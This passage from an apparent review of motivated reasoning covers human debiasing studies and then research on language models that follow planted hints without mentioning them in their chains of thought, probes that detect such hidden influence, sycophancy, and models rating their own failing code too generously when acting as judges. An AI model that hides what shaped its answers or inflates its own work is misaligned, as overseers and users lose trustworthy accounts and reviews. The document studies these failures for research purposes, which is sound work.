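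Lord, Lepper and Preston came closer to studying motivated reasoning in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They gave students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one suggesting that it does and one that it does not. Students in this situation usually find the study that supports their side more convincing, and often come away with more extreme views.

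Some of the students were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but this made no difference. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students no longer favored the study that agreed with them, and their views did not become more extreme.

The instruction that worked had people run a version of the counterfactual test in their heads. The comparison with the other group is useful because both groups were told to be fair, but only one was told how. The results support Kunda's explanation of why appeals for accuracy often fail.

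The experiment does not show how well the procedure would work on a financial interest. The students had both firm beliefs and wishes about the death penalty, and the researchers did not separate the effects of the two. Imagining the opposite result is easier when reading a single study than when judging a safety report, where a reviewer would have to do it for every test and every borderline case. She may also misjudge how she would have reacted to the opposite result. She might have questioned a test's methods if it had gone badly for the product, but she has to recognize this while looking at a test that went well.

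### Training games

Training tries to make such procedures a habit. Morewedge and colleagues tested two forms of training in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). Some participants played a computer game that gave them feedback on the biases in their decisions and let them practice avoiding them. Others watched an instructional video. One experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes) and the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character instead of their circumstances. A second experiment covered anchoring and two other biases.

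Early attempts at training had mostly failed. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times. These effects are substantial for a single session and lasted longer than many researchers would have expected.

The participants knew that they were in a study of decision-making, so they may have been unusually careful. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed this problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They used the game with 290 graduate students who also had to solve a business case for their courses. In the case, modeled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race despite a history of engine failures. The danger becomes clear only to people who also examine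 the races without engine failures.

The students did not know that the case was connected to the training. Depending on their course schedules, some solved it before playing the training game and others afterwards. Those who had already played were less likely to choose to race, and their written answers suggested that they had looked less one-sidedly for evidence in favor of racing. Students were not randomly assigned to train first, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the result.

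Both studies bear only indirectly on motivated reasoning. Confirmation bias is one way a wish can distort judgment, so training that weakens it should help somewhat. But the students gained nothing from deciding to race, and neither study tested whether the training would work when people had a financial reason to ignore it. A trained reviewer would also still have to be willing to apply what she had learned when doing so threatened her bonus.

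### Accountability and disclosure

A reviewer might also judge more carefully if they expected to have to justify their judgments to someone, which researchers call accountability. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under specific conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will need to justify it, and they must not know what the audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how people reached a judgment than with what they concluded.

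A 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger illustrates why these conditions matter. Participants gave their views on political questions, and some expected to explain those views to a stranger. Those who did not know the stranger's politics thought about the questions in a more balanced way, while those who did tended to move towards the stranger's position. Participants who learned that they would have to explain their views only after committing to them became more defensive and produced more reasons why they had been right.

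A reviewer who reports to the manager in charge of a launch knows which verdict the manager would welcome, so accountability to that manager could strengthen her bias. Much of the research Lerner and Tetlock reviewed concerned biases in judgments where people had no personal stake, such as giving too much weight to first impressions. It is therefore better evidence about careless reasoning than about motivated reasoning.

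Disclosure leaves the judgment to the interested party and tells everyone else about the interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested it by asking participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely gave them advice. The researchers paid some advisers more for accurate estimates and others more for high ones. In some of the pairs with a conflict of interest, the estimator knew how the adviser was paid.

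Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20. When the conflict of interest was disclosed, the second figure rose to about $24. Cain and colleagues propose that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice, or because they felt freer to do so after giving fair warning. People did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

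Some of this exaggeration was presumably deliberate, so the experiment is weaker evidence about advisers who believe their own biased advice. A reviewer who has persuaded herself that a product is safe has no reason to exaggerate after disclosing her bonus. Her readers would still have to decide how much to discount her report, because they could infer from the bonus which way her verdict might lean but not how far.

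## Language models that justify an answer they were steered towards

The counterfactual test is easy to run on a language model. Researchers ask a question with an added cue that favors one answer, then ask it again without the cue.

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman used this method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to models' prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought did not mention the cause. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

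These experiments showed that a model's stated reasons can omit what determined its answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked inside the model for traces of the omitted influence.

### The same question with and without a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin gave each model a multiple-choice question on its own, then the same question with a hint that favored one option. They did this for every option in turn, so most of the hints were wrong. If *a*₀ is the answer without a hint, *h* is the option the hint favors and *a*ₕ is the answer with the hint, nearly all responses fall into three categories:

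| Category | Condition | Example, when the model answers A without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | *a*₀ ≠ *h* and *a*ₕ = *h* | The hint favors B, and the model answers B |
| Resistant | *a*₀ ≠ *h* and *a*ₕ = *a*₀ | The hint favors B, and the model answers A |
| Aligned | *a*₀ = *h* and *a*ₕ = *h* | The hint favors A, and the model answers A |

In one case that counts as motivated reasoning, a model first answered A to a science question. When the researchers added a tag marking B as the correct choice, the model answered B and argued for it in its chain of thought without mentioning the tag.

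Someone who sees only the response to the hinted question can recognize a resistant response, because its answer differs from the hint. Motivated and aligned responses look alike, because in both the model gives the hinted answer and argues for it. Telling them apart requires seeing how the model answers the same question without the hint.

Models occasionally switched to an option other than the hinted one. If hints only made models switch answers at random, a model with four options would switch to an unhinted option twice as often as to the hinted one. Switches to unhinted options were uncommon, so the content of the hint must explain most of the changes.

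The experiment used three small models, each with about 4 to 8 billion publicly available weights: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from four collections: MMLU (many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science), AQuA (algebra) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). Some hints were statements that an expert favored an option. Others were tags like the one in the science example, or short answers inserted into the conversation as if the model had already given them.

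The inserted answer changed the models' answers most often, and the tag changed them least often. But the inserted answer came with a request to explain the reasoning, which invites the model to defend whatever it appears to have said.

Hints changed the models' answers least often on algebra and more often on everyday knowledge. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning in people would predict this pattern, because a wrong answer is harder to justify convincingly when anyone can check the calculation.

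### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model uses these to calculate the next token. A probe is a separate, much smaller statistical model that learns to predict something from activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on activations labeled with the categories above, then tested the probes on new questions.

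Their probes compare a new set of activations, *x*, with each training example, *x*′. The similarity between the two is

exp(−√((*x* − *x*′)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *x*′)) / *L*),

where the matrix *M* determines how much each direction of difference counts and *L* determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Training alternates between fitting predictions with the current *M* and updating *M* to emphasize the directions that affect the predictions most.

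For the expert and tag hints, the researchers discarded every response whose chain of thought contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". The probes therefore had to work on responses that did not openly mention the hint.

For comparison, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, read the hinted question, a description of the hint, the whole chain of thought and the answer. It then estimated whether the answer would have been different without the hint. The researchers scored both methods by how often each ranked a randomly chosen motivated response above a randomly chosen aligned one. Guessing would score 50%.

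Probes that read the activations before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text. Probes that read them after the reasoning did better, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. In the science example, the probe detected the tag's influence, which GPT-5-nano had missed.

The early probes were also tested on the harder task of distinguishing motivated responses from both aligned and resistant ones. They ranked 65–82% of pairs correctly, depending on the model, questions and hint, which is well above chance but too unreliable for judging a single response.

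Another set of probes predicted which option the hint had favored. For Qwen on MMLU questions with an expert's hint, a probe on one middle layer was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, fell to near the chance level of 25% midway through, and rose to 95% at the end. But probes could also recover the hint when the model had resisted it, so its presence in the activations does not prove that it determined the answer.

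The activations thus contain evidence of the hint's influence that the stated reasons leave out. A model that rereads its own chain of thought to check for bias has the same problem as the observers who listened to Pronin and Kugler's test-takers thinking aloud, because the text contains little evidence of the bias. The probe avoids this problem, but it is an external measurement rather than introspection by the model.

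The comparison with GPT-5-nano somewhat favors the probes. They were trained on thousands of labeled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions, and a more capable model might have detected more from the text. The probes may also have picked up something simpler than rationalization. A hint can more easily sway a model that is unsure of its answer, so a probe that measured only uncertainty would still identify many motivated responses. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features their probes rely on or whether those features cause the behavior.

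*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides some causal evidence, though without planted hints. Five small models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement about sports was plausible. On most tasks, a probe could predict the final answer before the model wrote any reasoning. The probe did worse on logic puzzles, where the models benefited most from reasoning step by step.

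Cox and colleagues then altered the activations along the direction their probe had found, pushing the model towards the opposite answer. This flipped the answer often, and more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. The reasoning also changed. One model stated that Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which supported its new answer. Other responses gave true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. The same intervention rarely flipped answers in a reasoning model.

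### Whether following a hint is just deference

An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that follows an expert's hint may be reasoning well, just as a student may be when she changes her answer because a professor disagrees with it.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found considerable support for this view in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim in favor of a wrong option. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from a credible outside source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the text gave it a better record of accuracy.

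Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that the models were not mainly trying to please the user.

A model that resists misleading hints may also reject helpful ones. In another test, where half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake, Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Sonnet 5 but also harder to correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from trustworthy sources, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions meant to reduce deference to users also made models less willing to accept good corrections.

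Deference to evidence does not explain everything, though, because the models gave more weight to an unsupported claim from the user than to the same claim from a neutral third party. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measure this difference by asking a model for a probability with no opinion present, with a third party's opinion and with the user's. They treat the extra shift towards the user's opinion as sycophancy. They found such shifts in several models, on tasks that included moral judgments.

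Deference also doesn't justify leaving the hint out of the explanation, since a student who trusts her professor can say so. The responses that Mirtaheri and Belkin kept argued for the hinted answer on other grounds. In some of them, the hint may have led the model to reconsider and find good reasons, especially when the hint was correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not analyze correct and misleading hints separately, so it is unclear how often this happened. Their "motivated" category is therefore broader than motivated reasoning in people, since it covers responses in which the hint changed the answer, whatever led the model to follow it.

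### Preferences that come from training

Howe and Carroll's experiment is less open to this objection. Their model had no expert to defer to, and its written principles favored the opposite of what training had rewarded. They tested choices between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble, and between a reward now and a larger one later. In one response, the model recommended the immediate reward even though its principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, giving as one reason that the larger reward might no longer be needed in a year.

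A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The ratings rose as training progressed. To check them, one of the researchers rated 50 responses from a model that had learned to prefer the immediate reward and then received principles favoring the later one. The researcher and Gemini gave the same score to 27 responses and were within one point on 46. When the researchers grouped the scores into low (1–2) and high (3–5), Cohen's kappa was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

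The two raters agreed well, but both may have relied on the same shortcut. Gemini had access to the principles, so it may have marked reasoning as motivated partly because it led to the forbidden recommendation, and the human rater could have done the same. Reasoning rated as genuine declined at about the same rate as obedience to the principles, which would happen whether the ratings measured distorted reasoning or only disobedience.

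The instructions may also have encouraged the model to justify its answer after the fact, because they asked what it thought the right response was before it worked through the principles. When Howe and Carroll simply told the model to follow the principles, it did so more often, but in most settings its obedience still declined over training. They ran each experiment only once, so they could not say how much the results would vary between training runs.

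Motivated reasoning of this kind misled a small automated reviewer increasingly often as training went on, but rarely misled a more capable one.

A trained preference is harder to test for than a hint, which a tester can delete from the question to see whether the answer changes. Howe and Carroll could compare models they had trained in opposite directions, but someone using a commercial model usually has no such counterpart.

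### Faithful reasoning can still be biased

The hint experiments and the training experiment reveal different problems. A chain of thought that gives reasons for B but omits the hint that led the model to B is unfaithful. If the model had written that it chose B because the expert did, its reasoning would have been faithful, even if the expert was unreliable.

Howe and Carroll's model could have given a faithful account of its reasoning and still misled its readers. Suppose training made it give too much weight to convenience, and it then recorded every consideration and the weight it gave each. The record would be complete, but the reasoning would still favor the rewarded answer. Asking a model to disclose more can help when it omits a hint, but doesn't help much when the bias lies in how it weighs the considerations it discloses.

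Biased answers also don't always come with biased reasoning. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, such as who committed a crime when the text does not say. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. Another language model labeled the biased reasoning, so labeling errors may explain some of the mismatch. The reasoning did affect the answers, since inserting unbiased reasoning made all five models' answers less biased.

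These biases involve stereotypes rather than an interest in a conclusion, but they pose a similar practical problem. Someone who looked for bias only in the written reasoning would misjudge many of the answers.

### Political personas and cues that work on people

Other researchers have tried to produce motivated reasoning in models by giving them identities. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Dash, Reymond, Spiro and Caliskan assigned models traits such as political affiliation and gender. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that personas can bias models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning.

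When a model is told to answer as a committed partisan, motivated reasoning is difficult to distinguish from accurate role-play, because an accurate imitation would include the partisan's biases. Persona studies show that models can reproduce motivated reasoning on request, but they are weaker evidence of how a model reasons without an assigned persona.

Pate and colleagues therefore left out the personas. They repeated four political experiments, originally run on 8,558 people in total, with ten models from five companies. In one original experiment, telling some participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation made them side with their party more. Other experiments had varied how polarized an issue appeared or how much it affected the participant personally.

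No model closely reproduced the human pattern of opinions across the experimental conditions. Many models often declined to give an opinion, and only three answered often enough to be analysed in all four experiments. Adding demographic descriptions to one of the experiments did not produce a match either.

A reminder of party loyalty is unlikely to sway a model that belongs to no party, but the same kind of model may still engage in motivated reasoning by defending an answer that a hint or its training favors. These results suggest that researchers cannot treat a model's lack of response to a cue that biases people as proof that the model is unbiased.

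### Whether the results apply to larger models

Mirtaheri and Belkin's models are far smaller than the leading ones, and Howe and Carroll tested only one small model. Shapira and colleagues found that recent commercial models still give up correct answers because of unsupported claims, but this does not establish whether larger models also hide the influence of a hint.

Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights, the largest with 685 billion parameters. A hint switched the model's answer to the hinted option in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models. Model size explained only about 7% of this variation, so larger models do not necessarily acknowledge hints more or less often.

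How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 79% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, 54% of those attributed to an expert, and 36% of those that said the model had given the same answer before, which would be the easiest to mistake for the model's own judgment.

The rates depend heavily on the method. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints it followed, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same responses differently raised the average across all models from 70% to 83%.

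A rough keyword search found a mention of a hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but in 29% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the final answer would therefore miss many of the acknowledgments.

Large models can also settle on an answer long before their reasoning reveals it, at least when the question is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU questions, the probes could often predict the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before another model could infer it from the text. On difficult science questions, the probes and the model reading the text improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the written reasoning helped produce the answer. The difference between easy and hard questions was smaller for GPT-OSS.

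Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek models of different sizes on MMLU and found that the probes could predict the largest model's answers earliest. Results from small models may therefore understate how often a large model writes reasons for an answer it has already settled on, at least for easy questions. These questions had no planted hints, and the model may have known the answer, so settling early is not in itself a bias.

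Models can also reason dishonestly about difficult questions. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude was given a hard math problem with an incorrect hint, it sometimes constructed a plausible argument for the hinted answer.

Anyone with access to a commercial model can ask it the same question with and without a hint, but probes require the model's activations, which companies generally do not share for their leading products. The developer therefore usually decides whether anyone probes those models for influences that their stated reasons leave out.

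## Language models that grade their own work

Probing a model's activations requires access and expertise, so developers often ask the model to grade its own work instead. For example, a coding agent may change a program, review the change and tell the user that it is ready. The agent should be a well-informed reviewer because it already has the whole problem in its context. Researchers can test whether it is also a fair reviewer by showing the same model the same work as if it came from somewhere else.

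### The same code in two kinds of conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran this test on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Their main test of code used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. A model received a problem and the relevant files, and wrote a patch, a code change meant to fix the problem. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. They then ran each project's own tests to see which patches worked.

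The model rated the correctness of each patch on a ten-point scale in three settings. In the baseline, the user presented the patch in a new conversation as a proposed solution, without saying who wrote it. In the previous-turn setting, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn setting, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response. The code was the same in all three settings, and only its place in the conversation implied who had written it.

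Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as Mirtaheri and Belkin did for their probes, to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn setting and 0.89 in the same-turn setting. GPT-5 therefore misranked about 1 pair in 100 when the code seemed to come from elsewhere, and 8 to 11 in 100 when the code was visibly its own.

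The model inflated its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of passing ones, which narrowed the gap between them. If it had added one point to everything it wrote, the ranking would have stayed the same and a developer could have compensated by raising the passing mark. But no passing mark can fully correct for the inflation, because it went mainly to failing patches.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same layouts, as if Claude had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the position of the code in the conversation does not explain the effect by itself. Across pairs of models, the inflation was largest when a model rated code it had actually written. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on examples written by people or other models could therefore conclude that it is a reliable reviewer, and then deploy it to review its own code, which it does not do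 reliably.

Merely stating who wrote the code had little effect. In fresh conversations, the researchers told models that a patch was their own, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author, and each model's average risk ratings usually differed by no more than half a point. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating and found no consistent change in the bias.

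This is a counterfactual test, but it is less clear that an interest caused the change in the ratings. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to the way people defend a course of action because they have already committed to it. They suggest that training models to behave like coherent agents may contribute, but they did not establish the cause. In the same-turn setting, the bias could also come from a misunderstanding of the problem that carries over from writing the patch to rating it, which would not be favoritism. This explains less of the previous-turn result, where the model rates the patch in a separate reply.

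The conversations were short and simple, so the size of the bias in a long working session is unknown. The bias was weaker and less consistent in question-answering tasks, where the models rated material they had not produced. The obvious remedy is for a developer to copy the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating, which takes little effort and also lets the developer leave out other biasing facts. Some safeguards, such as asking a model to confess what it did wrong in its last answer, cannot use this remedy because they are designed to run in the original conversation.

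### Choosing one's own answer

When a model grades its own work in a new conversation, it isn't told who wrote the work, but it may still favor the work because of its content. Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with two other effects that researchers measure differently.

| Effect | What the model does | What the researchers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | Rates a piece of work | Whether the conversation presents the same work as the model's own |
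| Self-preference | Chooses between answers or scores them | Whether the model or another model wrote the answer |
| Self-correction blind spot | Continues after an error | Whether the same error is in the user's message or the model's own reply |

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) measured how much language models favor their own answers. It used a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models, and had eight models make the same comparisons. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed 42.5% of the time. The difference, 0.52, is the paper's measure of GPT-4's bias. A score of 0 would mean that GPT-4 was equally likely to agree with people in both cases.

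GPT-4 favored its own answers without being told which ones it had written. Wataoka and colleagues think familiarity explains this preference. A text's perplexity measures how improbable it is according to a given model, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Most of the open models they examined rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did, by about the same amount whether or not the model had written the answer. A model could therefore prefer its own answers without recognizing them. The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

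In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how often a model acting as judge chose its own answers with how often a panel of outside models chose them. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own 18.7 percentage points more often than the panel did. After another model rewrote both answers in the same lively style, the gap fell to 7.2 points.

Much of what looks like self-preference may be plain inability to judge. A model that got a question wrong is poorly placed to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than its rival's, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from a different model. If *s* is the probability that the judge votes for an answer, the bias that remains is

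*s*(own bad answer) − *s*(another model's bad answer).

On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one 65.4% of the time. It also chose other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, so only 23.3 percentage points were specific to its own work. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 10% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained after controlling for how often models choose other models' wrong answers. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 favored other models' inferior summaries more than it favored its own inferior ones.

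The part that remained was larger in bigger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose steadily on MMLU from 3 points in a model with 3 billion weights to 19 points in one with 72 billion. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite in the same family, with an excess of 41.7 points in the smallest model and 2.1 in one with 14 billion weights. The two results may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues averaged over all questions, and a strong model has fewer bad answers to overrate. Roytburg and colleagues looked only at the bad answers and found that stronger models favored their own more than weaker models did.

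The control helps explain the bias, but it matters less to anyone relying on the verdict. A judge that accepts 42% of other models' mistakes is a weak safeguard, even if it accepts its own at the same rate.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average, but the other judges tended to like the same selections. After the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the average advantage for a model's own selections was 0.003 points.

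A bias returned when selections were labeled: calling one "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its rating by 0.43 points, no matter which model had made it. This conflicts less than it seems to with Khullar and colleagues' finding that stated authorship hardly matters, because differences of up to half a point on a ten-point scale leave room for an effect of this size. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points out of 10 and lowered the score for feasibility. Choosing story elements is also a matter of taste, so a judge has little besides the label to go on, whereas code can be judged by whether it works.

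### Errors that a model corrects only in other people's text

A low rating is of limited use unless the model can also fix what is wrong. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. The self-correction blind spot is

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message),

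where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%.

Language models often fail to correct errors in their own output, even though they correct the same errors when users present them, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the failure. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, and it was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. It appeared even with errors in trivial arithmetic.

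Tsui traces the blind spot to what the models read in training. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that signals a change of mind. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average without any training, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The blind spot therefore looks more like a missing habit than a defense of the model's own work, although it resembles the bias blind spot in people.

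However, planted errors are a poor guide to how many real errors a model can catch. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to correct the rest, in which case moving the text to a new conversation would not help.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar contrast in reasoning models. They inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models while the models solved grade-school mathematics problems. In 55–78% of cases, the error led the reasoning to a wrong result, but the final answer was still right. Without inserted errors, the smallest model's reasoning reached a wrong result on 17.5% of the problems, and its final answer was right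 in about one in nine of those cases (1.9% of all problems).

The likely reason is that a planted slip contradicts what the model would have calculated itself. The model's own errors follow from how it understood the problem, and they have already survived any checking it did along the way. Someone checking her own safety report faces the same difficulty when its remaining flaws all follow from a premise she accepts.

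### From self-refinement to training

Self-correction looked more promising in early results. *Are You Sure?* (2023) describes how several groups had models improve their answers using feedback on their earlier output, a method that Madaan and colleagues called Self-Refine. The method was appealing because it needed no extra training or human reviewer.

Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models could not improve their reasoning by reviewing their answers using only their own judgment, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. Performance sometimes got worse, since a model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones may also change the right ones. Outside feedback helped models fix more of their code when they saw the results of running it, and verify answers better when they had a search engine or calculator. Huang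 and colleagues also argued that self-correction should have to outperform a simple alternative that uses similar computing power, such as generating several answers and taking the most common one.

The problem persists in newer models not trained for the task. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked four models to review and revise their answers on eight tests, six on social bias and two on science and mathematics. Average scores fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Scores fell most on tests with no calculation to redo. Qwen3-8B, for example, dropped from 72.4% to 20.6% on one of the bias tests, but only from 87.2% to 84.4% in mathematics.

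Feng and colleagues also forced models to begin their reasoning with a stereotype, for example that a chief executive needs to be dominant. In 12–33% of cases, the models then produced a word such as "Wait" or "But", but usually still justified the stereotype. An expression of doubt in a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model has reconsidered.

Training changed the result modestly. Feng and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 examples, many of which showed a biased answer followed by a corrected one. A round of self-correction then raised the model's average score by 0.3 to 0.5 points instead of lowering it. Most of the benefit of training was in the model's first answers, which averaged at least 80.6%, compared with 77.5% for the best untrained model. Self-correction helped most in mathematics, where it added 2 to 3 points.

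In mathematics and programming, a model can recalculate its answer, and training can also teach it to correct itself. When an automatic check can tell whether the final answer is right, reinforcement learning rewards a model for abandoning a mistaken line of reasoning, since persisting with it scores nothing. Tsui credits this kind of training for much of the self-correction in reasoning models. No automatic check exists for judgments such as whether a product is safe enough to release, so human raters or other models have to score them. Training may then reward a convincing defense of a bad answer as readily as a correction.

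### How independent a second model is

If a model is a poor judge of its own work, a developer can have a different model check it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from the same family of models, and solutions from other families. Checking their own work helped little, and checking across families was often more useful. Stronger models were less effective at checking themselves and more effective at checking other families. The study attributes this to models favoring solutions that resemble their own reasoning, which makes their own errors look right and other families' errors easier to notice.

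A sibling model can inherit the bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had trained human annotators rate more than 5,000 answers from nine models, then had the same nine models rate them. They modeled each judge's rating, in simplified form, as

leniency + *β* × human rating + *γ* (if the answer is the judge's own) + *λ* (if it comes from the judge's family).

The first two terms account for a judge that is generous to everyone or follows human opinion only loosely, so *γ* and *λ* measure the remaining favoritism. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive *γ*, and judges from both families also had a positive *λ*, while Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models' average scores. Most averages fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by 0.02, about the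 size of the bias.

Family bias does not appear in every test. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle risks to children, uses three leading models as graders and also evaluates them. Its developers compared the graders' results and found no strong sign that graders went easier on their own family.

Choosing a judge from another company reduces favoritism, but does much less to prevent shared mistakes. The 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which covered more than 350 models, also examined what makes two models choose the same wrong answer. On the test with 71 models, coming from the same company raised the rate of agreement by about 2 percentage points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by about 13 points. The most accurate models, which a developer would most want as reviewers, are thus the most likely to share an error.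 Judges also marked down models more accurate than themselves, because they failed to identify correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can limit a panel of model judges. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models may account for some of the shortfall, since their votes counted as much as the best model's.

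### Models that are too hard on themselves

Some models instead underrate their own answers. Llama 3 8B had a negative *γ* in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study, meaning that it rated its own answers lower than the human ratings warranted. The gap was largest for faithfulness to the source text, where the human annotators saw little difference between models. Three of the eight models that Wataoka and colleagues tested, all of them old and weak by current standards, also underrated their own answers.

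Khullar and colleagues also found harshness in newer models. They asked ten models how harmful some essays were, none of which the models had written. When the conversation presented the essays as the model's own, seven of the ten judged them more harshly on average. The shift was 2.4 points for Gemma 3 27B and 0.65 for GPT-5, which had been too generous to its own failing code.

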